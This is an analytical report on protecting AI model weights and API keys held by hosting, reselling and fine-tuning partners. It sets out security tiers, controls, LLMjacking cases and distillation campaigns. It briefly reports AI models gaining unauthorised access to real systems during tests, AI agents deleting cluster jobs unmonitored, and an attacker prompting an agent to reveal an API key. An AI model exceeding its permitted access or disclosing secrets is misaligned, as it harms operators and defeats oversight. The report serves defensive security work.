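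Tier 4 requires more security than most developers can probably show for their own copies of the model. If the developer is at SL3, having a host at SL4 protects the model less than the contract suggests, because a state agency can attack the developer instead. A more workable contract would require the host to meet at least the developer's level from the first day and set a date by which both companies must reach SL4.

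### Four invented partners

| Partner | Holds weights? | Dangerous without safeguards? | Others exposed | Cut-off in minutes? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host of a frontier model | Yes | Yes | Other developers and thousands of customers | No | 4 |
| Hospital with an on-premises copy | Yes | No, similar models are public | No other organisations | No | 2 |
| Ten-person API reseller | No | Yes, but its keys reach only the guarded version | 300 customers | Yes | 2 |
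| Fine-tuning firm | Yes | No | Twelve clients | No | 3 |

The cloud host runs a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, so its tier is settled as soon as it receives the weights. A host that promises the developer SL5 now almost certainly can't deliver it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes an SL5 facility for running trained models, but a host that adds models constantly and serves customers over the internet would find it hard to accept the facility's constraints, which include limited connectivity and fixed software.

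The hospital uses its model to summarise discharge letters. A thief would get a permanent copy, but it would not be much better than models anyone can download, so most of the loss would be the developer's lost sales. The hospital's patient records are probably a more valuable target. Tier 2 covers only the risk the model adds and doesn't replace the hospital's duties towards its patients. If the developer later ships a much stronger model as a routine update, the hospital could move to Tier 4 without having changed anything itself. The contract should therefore require the hospital's tier to be reassessed before each major update.

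The reseller forwards requests with its own keys and doesn't store its customers' keys. A breach would expose the prompts of 300 customers, so the reseller is in Tier 2. If it started storing customers' cloud credentials for their convenience, it would move to Tier 3, because the developer couldn't cancel credentials that other companies issued. The reseller may decide that the feature isn't worth the extra duties, which would keep customers safer.

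The fine-tuning firm receives the weights of a closed, moderately capable model and keeps training data for twelve clients. If it tuned the model through the developer's API instead, its tier would depend only on the clients' data and would drop to Tier 2. RAND observes that most uses of a model don't require flexible access to the full weights. Changing what a partner holds may therefore be cheaper than protecting what it holds now, though some tuning methods need the weights.

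### Where the sorting is contestable

Suppose the reseller's model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, OpenAI offers vetted security professionals versions of its models that are more permissive about such work. If the reseller's keys gave access to such a version, anyone who stole them could use it too, and the reseller would move up to Tier 3. Otherwise it would stay in Tier 2, with resellers of harmless models.

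Safeguards sometimes fail, and a thief can do a lot before anyone revokes a key. But a ten-person reseller is unlikely to hold off a well-funded crime syndicate, whichever tier the contract assigns it. The developer can limit the number of calls per key, watch for attacks and sell the permissive version only to customers it deals with directly. Those steps would probably reduce the danger more than a stricter contract with the reseller.

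Tier 4 also depends heavily on what counts as "dangerous". The developer quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assigns only level 2 to its first threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recommends level 4 for its first threshold for automated machine-learning research, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt it. A model that reached either threshold would probably belong in Tier 4. A developer that sells through many hosts has a commercial reason to prefer the lower level, so the partner and any regulator should be able to see the test results behind it.

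Counting the organisations exposed is easy but crude, because one defence ministry may have more to lose than 300 small shops. A developer could let a single especially sensitive customer count as "many", but this would make the rule less predictable.

### One baseline or proportionate tiers

Supporters of a single baseline can argue that it is simpler, because every partner signs the same clause and an auditor needs only one checklist. It is also harder to game, since under a tiered system a host might split itself into subsidiaries that each appear to expose few customers. And a partner that looks unimportant can turn out to matter, as happened with the key that Cursor gave to Fireworks.

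A single baseline is hard to set for all partners. SL2 would leave frontier weights open to any insider, while SL4 would require a hospital to defend a replaceable model against foreign intelligence agencies. Suppose a control costs $200,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. If the theft would cost $1 million, the control prevents an expected loss of only $10,000 a year, far less than it costs. If the theft would cost $1 billion, the same control prevents an expected loss of $10 million a year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reason similarly about research secrets, and leave organisations to weigh each secret's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it.

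Fixed costs are hardest on small firms. RAND's measures for SL2 include having a qualified security team on call at all hours. A ten-person reseller would need more than four full-time staff just to keep one employee on duty for all 168 hours of the week. RAND accepts an outside team, which should be much cheaper, but the fee would still take a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a cloud company's. RAND also finds that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next. It is uncertain how many small partners a uniform SL3 requirement would drive out of business, but it would clearly favour the largest.

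RAND recommends that small and mid-sized organisations rely on large, trusted security platforms. That is sensible for each firm, since a specialist will usually do the job better. But if many firms follow the advice, fewer companies hold more secrets, and a breach at one of them exposes more customers. Those platforms then belong in a higher tier, and the small firms pay part of the cost of that tier through the platforms' prices.

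Setting a common minimum, with stricter tiers above it, meets most of the case for giving all partners the same duties. RAND's levels already work this way, because each includes all the measures of the levels below. If even Tier 1 partners must protect their keys and report a theft, a partner placed in too low a tier still has those duties. Thiergart and colleagues also grade by exposure. They base five levels of staff vetting on access to protected models, and their inventory ranks suppliers by how critical they are.

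Partners will find it harder to game the tiers if the developer assigns them and treats companies under common ownership as one partner. The same four questions apply to subcontractors. If the fine-tuning firm stores weights on a rented cluster, the cluster's owner also holds weights and needs the same tier. The firm can impose that tier through a flow-down clause, a contract term that passes its own duties on to a subcontractor. The firm's payroll software supplier doesn't need that tier because it holds no weights.

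## Minimum controls for partners that hold weights

A weight-holding partner's duties are easiest to work out by following a copy of the weights from the day the developer agrees to hand it over until the day the partner deletes it. Different people can steal the copy at each stage, so each stage needs different controls. Almost all of these controls come from contracts and voluntary guidance, and the guidance is often written for weights kept in the developer's own buildings. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, for instance, describes facilities that the developer controls, so a host would have to adapt it.

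### Approving the transfer

The developer needs an inventory of copies before it sends any weights to a partner. For each copy, the two companies record who holds it, which machines store it, why the partner needs it and when the partner must delete it. The inventory has to include backups, checkpoints and the temporary files that serving software leaves on each machine, because a thief can use any of them. The companies need this record to work out which models are at risk after a breach and to check at the end of the contract that the partner has deleted everything, though it doesn't prevent theft. Keeping the inventory mainly takes staff time, although a host that starts and stops servers all day will need software to keep it current. Nevo and colleagues go further and recommend keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems.

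Two people should also have to approve each new copy, so that a single dishonest employee, or an attacker with one employee's login, can't send the weights somewhere new. Anthropic's (2026) version history for its safety policy includes a similar, non-binding plan from October 2024. Staff would get only temporary access to weights, and only after giving a reason, using a hardware security key and obtaining another employee's approval. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is, Anthropic now also makes privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, which limits how long an attacker can use a stolen session.

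When weights are transferred to a partner, each company should provide one of the two approvers, so that neither can create a copy without the other knowing. Two colluding employees can still defeat the control, as can an approver who approves every request. Its main drawback is delay. A large host can't wait for two approvals every time it starts a server, but two people can approve an automated deployment program once and let it copy the weights to a fixed set of machines. Any change to the program or the set of machines needs new approval.

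### Delivery and storage

The developer should encrypt the weights before they leave its systems and send the decryption key by another route, so that anyone who intercepts the files or receives them by mistake cannot use them. The partner compares the digital fingerprint of the files it received with the developer's to detect any changes made in transit. These measures are standard and inexpensive.

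Thiergart and colleagues want stricter controls for the most dangerous models. Traffic between two sites would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device would not expose the traffic. Very large transfers would travel on encrypted disks instead of a network. This would hinder an attacker who has broken into the network, but every update would need couriers and guards and might take days. A hospital with a Tier 2 model does not need this level of protection.

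Once the files are in the partner's storage, their safety depends on who holds the encryption key. If the partner keeps it beside the files, an intruder who takes over the storage system will probably find both. The developer can instead keep a master key in its own hardware and use it to encrypt the key that opens the files. When one of the partner's servers starts up, it sends the encrypted file key to the developer, which checks the request and returns the key decrypted. Someone who steals a disk or backup then can't decrypt the weights on it, and the developer can prevent more machines from loading the model. But it can't cut off machines that have already loaded the model, because they hold the decrypted weights in memory.

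The arrangement makes the host depend on the developer. If the developer's key service fails, servers that restart can't load the model, and the host's customers lose their service through no fault of the host. The contract should therefore require a backup key service and state when the developer may withhold keys. A hospital that relies on the model at night might reasonably insist on keeping a sealed spare key on site, even though this weakens the protection.

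### Loading the model into protected memory

Ordinary serving software needs the decrypted weights, so at some point they sit in a machine's memory. On a normal server, an administrator with full privileges can read that memory, and so can malware that has obtained the same privileges. Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent this. The processor sets aside a region of memory that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, can't read. Together with a master key held by the developer, it works as follows:

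1. The host's machine starts the approved serving software inside the protected region.
2. The hardware issues cryptographic proof of which software is running there, a process called remote attestation.
3. The developer's key service checks the proof and releases the file key to the protected region only.
4. The software decrypts the weights inside the region and starts answering requests.

The host can then run the model, but its own administrators can't copy it. This is valuable to a developer because it can't supervise the host's staff. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible improvements in AI security, with help from more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. It places confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Three of its authors work for a company that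 sells security assessments to AI developers, though that interest is more relevant to their advice about audits than to this ranking.

Current hardware doesn't fully deliver this protection. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a protected region in the server's main processor, so a flaw there could also expose weights on the AI chip. Commercial chip makers don't claim that their chips resist physical attacks, so someone with tools and enough time alone with the server may still get the weights. An intruder might also combine individually authorised operations to send weights out. Chip makers take years to develop new security features, so a host can't just order them when a dangerous model arrives.

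Confidential computing also requires the host to have recent chips and to run its service without administrators looking inside, and it may slow the service somewhat. The slowdown depends on the workload, so the parties should measure it on the model being hosted before they agree a fee. For a Tier 4 host, the control is probably still worth having, because bribing or tricking an administrator is usually much easier than attacking a chip inside a guarded building.

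### Keeping development machines apart

Engineers usually protect the machines where they try out new code less strictly than the ones that serve customers, so weights on development machines are easier to steal. Fireworks' second intruder got as far as the company's development machines.

The simplest remedy is to keep real weights off development machines and have engineers test with a small or public model. Thiergart and colleagues put every system that reads protected weights into a separate zone, a "weight enclave", where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. An intruder who reaches the zone still can't install tools to copy the weights. But some faults appear only with the full model, and these take longer to fix because engineers must submit a signed test and wait for the result.

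### Limiting outbound traffic

Unlike most controls, a cap on outbound traffic can slow a theft even if the host has failed to keep an intruder out or notice the intrusion. A model's weights are far larger than the text it produces, so a host can limit the rate at which data leaves the serving machines to a level that is ample for text but makes copying the weights very slow. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, since an intruder who controls the servers could turn off a software cap.

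The time a thief needs to transfer a copy of the weights is the file size in bits divided by the transfer rate. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the transfer takes 800 seconds (about 13 minutes) at 10 gigabits a second, or 8 million seconds (about 93 days) at 1 megabit a second.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
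| A large model | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 93 days |
| The same model, shrunk to a quarter | 250 gigabytes | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 23 days |
| A small model | 15 gigabytes | 12 seconds | 20 minutes | 33 hours |
| A small fine-tuning file | 200 megabytes | Under a second | 16 seconds | 27 minutes |

A host can accept a cap of 1 megabit a second only if it serves few enough people at once. Models produce text in tokens, which in English average roughly four characters, or four bytes. A megabit is 125,000 bytes, so the cap allows about 31,000 tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second per user, that is enough for about 600 simultaneous users, or fewer once network overhead is included. A cloud platform with 100,000 simultaneous users would need about 160 megabits a second, and at that rate a thief could copy out a terabyte in 14 hours. Somebody would notice a theft that used the whole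 capacity, because it would crowd out the customers' answers, but a thief who used only a tenth of the capacity could take the terabyte in almost six days.

A large host can reduce how much data has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from responses before they cross the boundary. The host can also give each group of machines its own small cap on outgoing data. But a thief who controlled ten groups could take a tenth of the model from each and finish in about nine days instead of 93.

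The cap gives much less protection if the thief can shrink the file. Many models still work tolerably when each weight is stored in four bits instead of 16, which would cut the terabyte in the table to 250 gigabytes. Small files are a worse problem, because a private fine-tune that consists only of adjustments to a public model can be stolen in under half an hour even with the cap. A host like Fireworks therefore can't rely on a cap to protect its customers' work.

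An employee can still carry a terabyte of weights out of the building on a disk, and an intruder may find an uncapped connection, such as one for backups or remote maintenance. The cap also does not prevent distillation, which requires only the model's answers.

A working cap on outbound traffic only delays theft. It does little against an intruder who can go unnoticed for a year, so the host also has to track total outbound traffic and investigate any excess. It should occasionally test these controls by trying to smuggle out a dummy file as large as the model.

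Thiergart and colleagues say each organisation should set the rate based on the model's size and the expected attacker. To set a figure in a contract, the parties can work backwards from the delay they want. Suppose they want a theft to take at least 30 days, and they assume the thief can compress a one-terabyte model to a quarter of its size. The cap is then 2 trillion bits divided by 2.6 million seconds, or about 0.8 megabits a second.

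The serving machines should also be able to open outbound connections only to approved addresses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards, but a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's environment let them reach the internet. Blocking all unapproved addresses would probably have contained the models, and it would also hinder a thief trying to send weights out. The block is somewhat inconvenient for the host, because someone has to approve each new address.

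### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning exposes the weights to outside data and sometimes outside code, and it produces new files that a client may want to take away. A partner should do this work inside the protected zone with approved training programs. The client sends in examples and then sends requests to the tuned model but never receives its files, so someone posing as a client cannot use the tuning service to take the weights out. Clients with unusual methods will find this inconvenient, because the partner has to review their code first. The partner should list each checkpoint and finished version in the inventory at the same tier as the original model, since a complete tuned copy is as useful to a thief.

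Thiergart and colleagues would quarantine all outside data until automated checks and human reviewers have cleared it, because an attacker may have tampered with the training examples. They concede that no current method reliably detects what a skilled attacker has hidden. Most partners could start by recording who supplied which examples. This wouldn't prevent the attack, but it takes little effort and would help investigators find the source.

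### Staff and logs

Someone at the partner can change or switch off most of these controls. Staff vetting lowers the risk that this person is dishonest or open to blackmail. Thiergart and colleagues set five levels, and vetting at the top two includes verified interviews with the employee and with references. They leave open whether private companies can vet people well enough to resist the strongest states. Deep vetting is also slow and intrusive, and privacy and employment law may limit it. A partner will often get more for its money by reducing the number of people who can access the weights. In 2024, Anthropic planned to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights.

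Logs are useful evidence only if the people they might incriminate can't edit them. The partner should record each access to the weights, each use of a key and the volume of outbound traffic. It should send these records immediately to storage that its own administrators can add to but not change, preferably under the developer's control. If an intruder erases the logs on the partner's machines, the outside copy remains. The logs should omit customers' prompts and answers, because thieves could steal those too. The partner pays for storage and for someone to read the alerts.

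ai.rud.is recounts two lapses at Anthropic that show how logging can fail. For eleven months, a setting that switched off certain safety filters for outside contractors also switched off the record of what the filters would have caught. In the other lapse, AI agents worked on a sensitive computing cluster without any monitoring, and Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm it. A contract should forbid any setting that disables both a control and its log, and should require an alert when records stop arriving.

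Decoys take little effort to add. Anthropic's 2024 plan includes fake weight files that legitimate programs don't need to open, so an alert that someone has opened one is very likely to be genuine.

### Return or deletion

To give up weights, a partner has to delete its copies and certify this in writing, because sending a copy back leaves the original in place. If it stored the files only in encrypted form, destroying the keys makes every stored copy unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. A developer that holds the master key can do this itself. The partner still has to clear the memory of running machines, wipe any disk that ever held decrypted files, and check the result against the inventory.

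A signed deletion certificate is mainly useful legally, because a partner that signs a false one is in a weak position if the weights later turn up. It can't prove that no copy remains, and it doesn't help against an employee who has already made a private copy. Certification takes little work beyond finding every copy. The contract should exempt the access logs from deletion, because investigators may need them if a theft is discovered a year later.

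### What developers promise for partner environments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), a voluntary framework, leaves most of these points open and has no separate list of controls for copies that partners host. The company commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3, and a designated officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts, Anthropic thinks the whole industry would probably need security at roughly SL4, but it doesn't commit to reaching that level alone.

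Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is more specific and lists ten controls on weights, according to ai.rud.is. They include limits on outbound data, two-party approval, a list of programs allowed to run and restrictions on where in the cloud the weights may be stored. Anthropic has redacted caveats on six of the ten, and the public version doesn't identify which six. The protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or states with novel attack methods. Anthropic also warns that its exposure grows as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity, so customers shouldn't assume that every host of Claude is equally secure.

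OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework required stronger security controls once a model reached "High" capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, recommended a security level based on RAND's levels for each capability threshold. Both tied security to what a model can do, so the parties to a hosting contract still have to decide which controls the host's machines need. Developers revise these documents often, so a contract that refers to one should name the version.

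Such promises have been hard to check from outside. In 2023, AI companies made voluntary security commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 of these companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score for weight security was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores measure disclosure, and a company may have good reasons to keep its defences secret, so a low score doesn't show that its security was weak. Wang and colleagues also criticise the commitments for demanding the same things of very different companies, including some that mostly don't develop models. They recommend tailoring commitments to each layer of the supply chain, which would suit hosts better.

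### The dispute over Claude's cloud hosts

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect in May 2025. In it, Anthropic aimed to be highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal the weights of its ASL-3 models, including corporate espionage teams. It also committed to documenting how models in a partner's environment would meet the same criteria. While this version was in force, a public dispute arose over how far Anthropic's promise extended to its hosts.

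A critic argued that Anthropic was breaking this promise. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude and also compete with Anthropic. If a senior executive at one of them backed a theft, the company's espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and current data-centre hardware would not keep a moderately skilled team out. The critic thought an attempt unlikely, putting the combined chance for the three companies at about 6% within a year. But the policy covered corporate espionage teams and made no exception for those at Anthropic's hosts.

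A member of Anthropic's security staff replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to all deployment environments, including the cloud, and has made no exceptions. Anthropic's staff also pointed to a May 2025 amendment that excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the standard. The policy defined them as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. On this reading, an executive at a cloud company could be one of these insiders, so Anthropic had never promised to stop such an executive.

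The critic answered that nearly everyone outside Anthropic took "insider" to mean an Anthropic employee, and that the wider reading would extend the exception from perhaps 50–100 people to 2,000 or 3,000. A second staff member disputed those numbers because he counted only people with authorised access to the weights, most of whom he thought worked at Anthropic. He kept to his reading but said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

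The two sides also disagreed about the hardware. A defender of the cloud providers pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that none of its own operators, however senior, can reach customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in this claim. The critic replied that such a design may stop an administrator from getting in through software, but not a team that can take the machine apart. The critic seems right, since commercial chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they cover. Such an attack may still be unlikely, because it would be a serious crime and discovery could harm the host far more than the weights would benefit it.

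Later versions of the policy haven't resolved the disagreement. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026, and the July version has no equivalent of the disputed clause on partner environments. In its changelog, Anthropic still explains the May 2025 exclusion partly by the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft. That wording fits the critic's reading better, since a cloud company's staff are not Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's other reason was that the weapons threat it had in mind involves many people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to result from a way around the safeguards than from theft.

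Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic broke its promise, because they don't know which protections its hosts had in place. A developer can avoid the ambiguity in its own contracts by defining "insider" to include the host's staff and executives and listing which of them the controls must be able to stop.

### The US export rule of January 2025

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which for the first time covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. It attached security conditions to storing those weights abroad. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the department announced that it would rescind it and would not enforce it. Hosts have no duties under the rule today, but it is a precedent for making security a condition of permission to store weights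 in a particular place.

### A minimum list

Published sources support the duties in the first table, although they mostly address developers' own systems. The duties in the second table and the tiers in both go beyond those sources and rest on judgement. The tiers start at Tier 2, the lowest tier for partners that hold weights. If a partner must choose, it should put the inventory, two-person approval and outside logs first, because they cost little and the other controls depend on them.

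| Stage | Duty with published support | Source | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Two people approve each new copy, and access to weights expires | Anthropic; Thiergart and colleagues | 2 to 4 |
| Delivery | The developer encrypts the weights before sending them | Thiergart and colleagues | 2 to 4 |
| Loading | Confidential computing protects the weights in memory | Gekker and colleagues; Thiergart and colleagues | 4 |
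| Serving | Only approved programs run on machines that can read the weights | Anthropic; Thiergart and colleagues | 3 and 4 |
| Serving | Hardware caps outbound traffic | Thiergart and colleagues | 4 |
| All stages | Vetting becomes stricter as access grows | Thiergart and colleagues | 3 and 4 |
| All stages | The partner collects security logs centrally and monitors access to weights | Anthropic | 2 to 4 |

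| Stage | Duty based on judgement | Tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A shared inventory lists every copy, including backups and checkpoints | 2 to 4 |
| Approval | One of the two approvers works for the developer | 3 and 4 |
| Storage | The developer holds the master key and provides a backup key service | 3 and 4 |
| Serving | Development machines hold no real weights | 2 to 4 |
| Serving | The outbound cap makes a theft take at least 30 days, even if the thief shrinks the model to a quarter; a host too busy for this agrees a shorter time and adds monitoring | 4 |
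| Fine-tuning | Tuned versions stay on the protected machines and in the original model's tier | 3 and 4 |
| All stages | A copy of the logs goes to storage that the partner can't alter, and silence triggers an alert | 2 to 4 |
| Deletion | The parties destroy the keys, the partner checks its copies against the inventory, and a named officer signs the certificate | 2 to 4 |

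## Minimum controls for partners that hold only API access

A partner with only API access faces three risks. A thief may steal a key and run up charges on someone else's account. A customer may lie about its identity, perhaps because the developer doesn't sell to its country. Or someone may collect enough of the model's answers to train a rival model, which is called distillation. These risks overlap, since a company that wants to copy a model can use stolen keys or false names, but they require different controls. A spending cap, for example, limits the charges a thief can run up but does little to stop someone who collects answers slowly. The partner can't leak the model's weights, so it doesn't need protected memory or a cap on traffic leaving its servers.

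### The market for stolen access

LLMjacking means using stolen credentials to run language models on a victim's account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), a November report with Mandiant, describes how criminals make money from it. Some groups break into companies and take credentials. Others run services that Google calls LLM Mixers, which pool the stolen access and sell it to subscribers. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in individual incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before the access ended. Mandiant sees cases where victims call for help, so a typical theft is probably smaller.

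One of the resale services is Jet Night, whose supplier made the 500,000 calls in under eight hours. It sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Help Net Security reports that Google infers the service can profit only by using stolen keys. The victim's losses support this inference, since those eight hours cost nearly $1 million, about what 16,000 subscribers would pay for a month.

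Partners' keys are especially attractive to these services. Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google, said that criminals pay little for an individual's AI account but do pay for a company's, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. A reseller's key may carry the spending limit of hundreds of companies. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that the average advertised price of an AI account more than doubled during 2026, even though more sellers had appeared. That suggests demand has grown faster than supply.

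The thieves most often start with a stolen cloud credential. One group collected keys from public code and tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. Another ran a fake sign-up page where visitors pasted in text containing an active access token, which let the attackers in without a password or a second login step. In several of Mandiant's cases, the intruders turned on AI services that the victim kept switched off. A partner should therefore lock the services it doesn't use and treat any attempt to enable one as an emergency.

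### Limits on each key

A reseller should give each customer a separate key, so that it can see whose key is being misused and revoke only that one. The keys should also expire quickly, so that a thief can't use one found in last month's logs. A customer's server can prove its identity, receive a key that works for an hour and request another when that one expires.

Key expiry gives less protection against an attacker who can go back for another key. METR, a model evaluator, lost a key when an attacker found an exposed control page for an AI agent and prompted the agent to reveal the key. Over about three weeks, the attacker used it to consume credits that METR valued at about $600,000. Even if the key had been replaced every hour, the attacker could have asked the agent for each new one until METR closed the page.

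The developer can also reject requests that come from outside an agreed list of network addresses. This works well between a developer and a reseller, whose servers' addresses rarely change, but poorly for customers who connect from phones and hotels. It doesn't stop an attacker who works from inside the partner's own systems, because the requests then come from legitimate addresses, as happened in one case that Google observed.

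Each key should work only for the models its owner needs. This matters most if the partner can also use versions with reduced safeguards, and it makes a stolen key less valuable to services that advertise the most advanced models. Default settings may give keys much broader access. Truffle Security found 2,863 working Google keys on the public internet. Websites used many of them for harmless purposes such as embedding maps. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) explains that when a project's owner enabled the Gemini models, the project's existing keys gained access to them without warning. New keys also worked for every enabled service unless the owner restricted them. Google has since taken steps to detect and block leaked keys.

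Rate caps limit requests per minute, and spending caps limit the cost per day. Both are needed, and an email alert that a customer has passed its budget can't replace a cap that blocks requests, because a thief can spend a lot before anyone reads the alert. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) reports a case, described by the security company CrowdStrike, in which attackers made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

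A cap on each key isn't enough if a thief can create more keys. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes an attacker who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts to get around rate limits. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes another who asked the cloud provider to raise a victim's GPU allowance. The developer should therefore also cap the customer's and the reseller's total spending, and require a second person to approve any increase. A customer whose product suddenly becomes popular may lose service under these caps, so the reseller needs someone who can approve a higher one quickly.

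The contract should also settle who pays when a cap fails. Maruccia reports that after the theft that cost a three-person team about $82,000, Google said customers are responsible for securing their own credentials. That is a reasonable rule for the theft itself, but only the company that runs the billing system can stop the spending. If the parties agree on a cap and the developer's system lets charges exceed it, the developer should pay the excess.

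### A reseller with 200 customers

Suppose a reseller has 200 customers and lets each spend up to $500 a day. If they all share one key, its cap has to be $100,000 a day to cover everyone reaching the limit. Customers rarely all do so on the same day, so the reseller could perhaps lower the cap to $40,000. The table gives the most a thief could spend, assuming the customers made no requests.

| What the thief steals | One day | Three-day weekend | Three weeks | Customers who lose service when the reseller revokes the key |
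|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled key, full cap | $100,000 | $300,000 | $2.1 million | 200 |
| Pooled key, lower cap | $40,000 | $120,000 | $840,000 | 200 |
| One customer's key | $500 | $1,500 | $10,500 | 1 |
| One customer's key that expires after an hour | $500 | $500 | $500 | 1, until it gets a new key |

The last row assumes that the thief can't fetch another key. Its figure doubles if the thief's hour of access spans midnight, when the daily cap resets.

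Lowering the pooled cap reduces the bill, but a thief who uses up the $40,000 then stops the service for all 200 customers, which puts the reseller under pressure to raise the cap during the theft. The reseller may also hesitate to revoke the shared key because that disconnects everyone. If each customer had a separate key, revoking one would be easy to justify even on a vague suspicion.

Separate keys help only if a thief can't steal them all at once. If the reseller keeps all 200 in one file, an intruder who copies the file can again spend $100,000 a day, and the reseller must revoke 200 keys instead of one.

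### Gateways and stored secrets

When a gateway holds keys for several developers, no single developer can cap the total loss, because each sees only the spending on its own models. Suppose the reseller in the example stored keys for four developers, each with a cap of $500 per customer per day. A thief who stole all the keys could spend $400,000 a day, and each developer would see at most a quarter of it.

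Such a gateway should keep the keys in a vault, a separate service with its own administrators and logins. In the safest arrangement, the gateway never receives the developers' keys. It sends the customer's request to the vault, which checks that the customer may use that model, attaches the right key and forwards the request to the developer. An intruder who takes over the gateway can still send requests while they have access, but can't copy the keys and use them elsewhere. This arrangement would also have protected METR's key, because the AI agent would never have received it.

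The vault adds a short delay to each request and can stop the whole service if it fails, but these drawbacks are worth accepting for a gateway with hundreds of customers. A ten-person firm would probably do better to buy a vault than to build one. Administrators should also use separate credentials from those used for ordinary requests, because the attacker who exploited LiteLLM turned ordinary access keys into administrator credentials.

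Secrets also leak from places that people don't think of as key storage, such as the evaluation jobs at Fireworks and the customer settings at Northflank. AI tools on developers' computers often keep paid keys in plain text in their settings files, according to ITmedia, and some password-stealing programs now look for those files. In one of Mandiant's cases, the intruder searched the victim's data tables for stored settings containing more keys.

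To prevent this, a job's settings should contain only the name of a secret, which the vault looks up when the job runs. Logging software should mask anything that looks like a key before it writes a line. The partner can also search its old logs and code for keys, most of which have a recognisable format. These measures take little effort. Masking misses keys in unusual formats, so the partner should revoke and replace any key that has ever appeared in a log.

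### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation is harder to stop because the copier may pay for each request and stay within every cap. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accused Chinese companies of doing this through false accounts. In February 2026, OpenAI warned US lawmakers that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to get around OpenAI's defences, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000).

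Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies used proxy services that resell access to its models. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. The services spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and third-party cloud platforms, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned with a new one. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

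*White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of running 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 accounts in six weeks. In September, Anthropic reported that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

OpenAI's clearest account is of a July campaign to extract its models' internal reasoning, which the final answer leaves out. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI sends this reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next request. The operators copied an encrypted block from one conversation and asked a model in another to write out its contents. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000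 requests that fitted this pattern, though not all succeeded. OpenAI stresses in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that nobody broke its encryption. It eventually linked more than 15,000 users to related activity and says it had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

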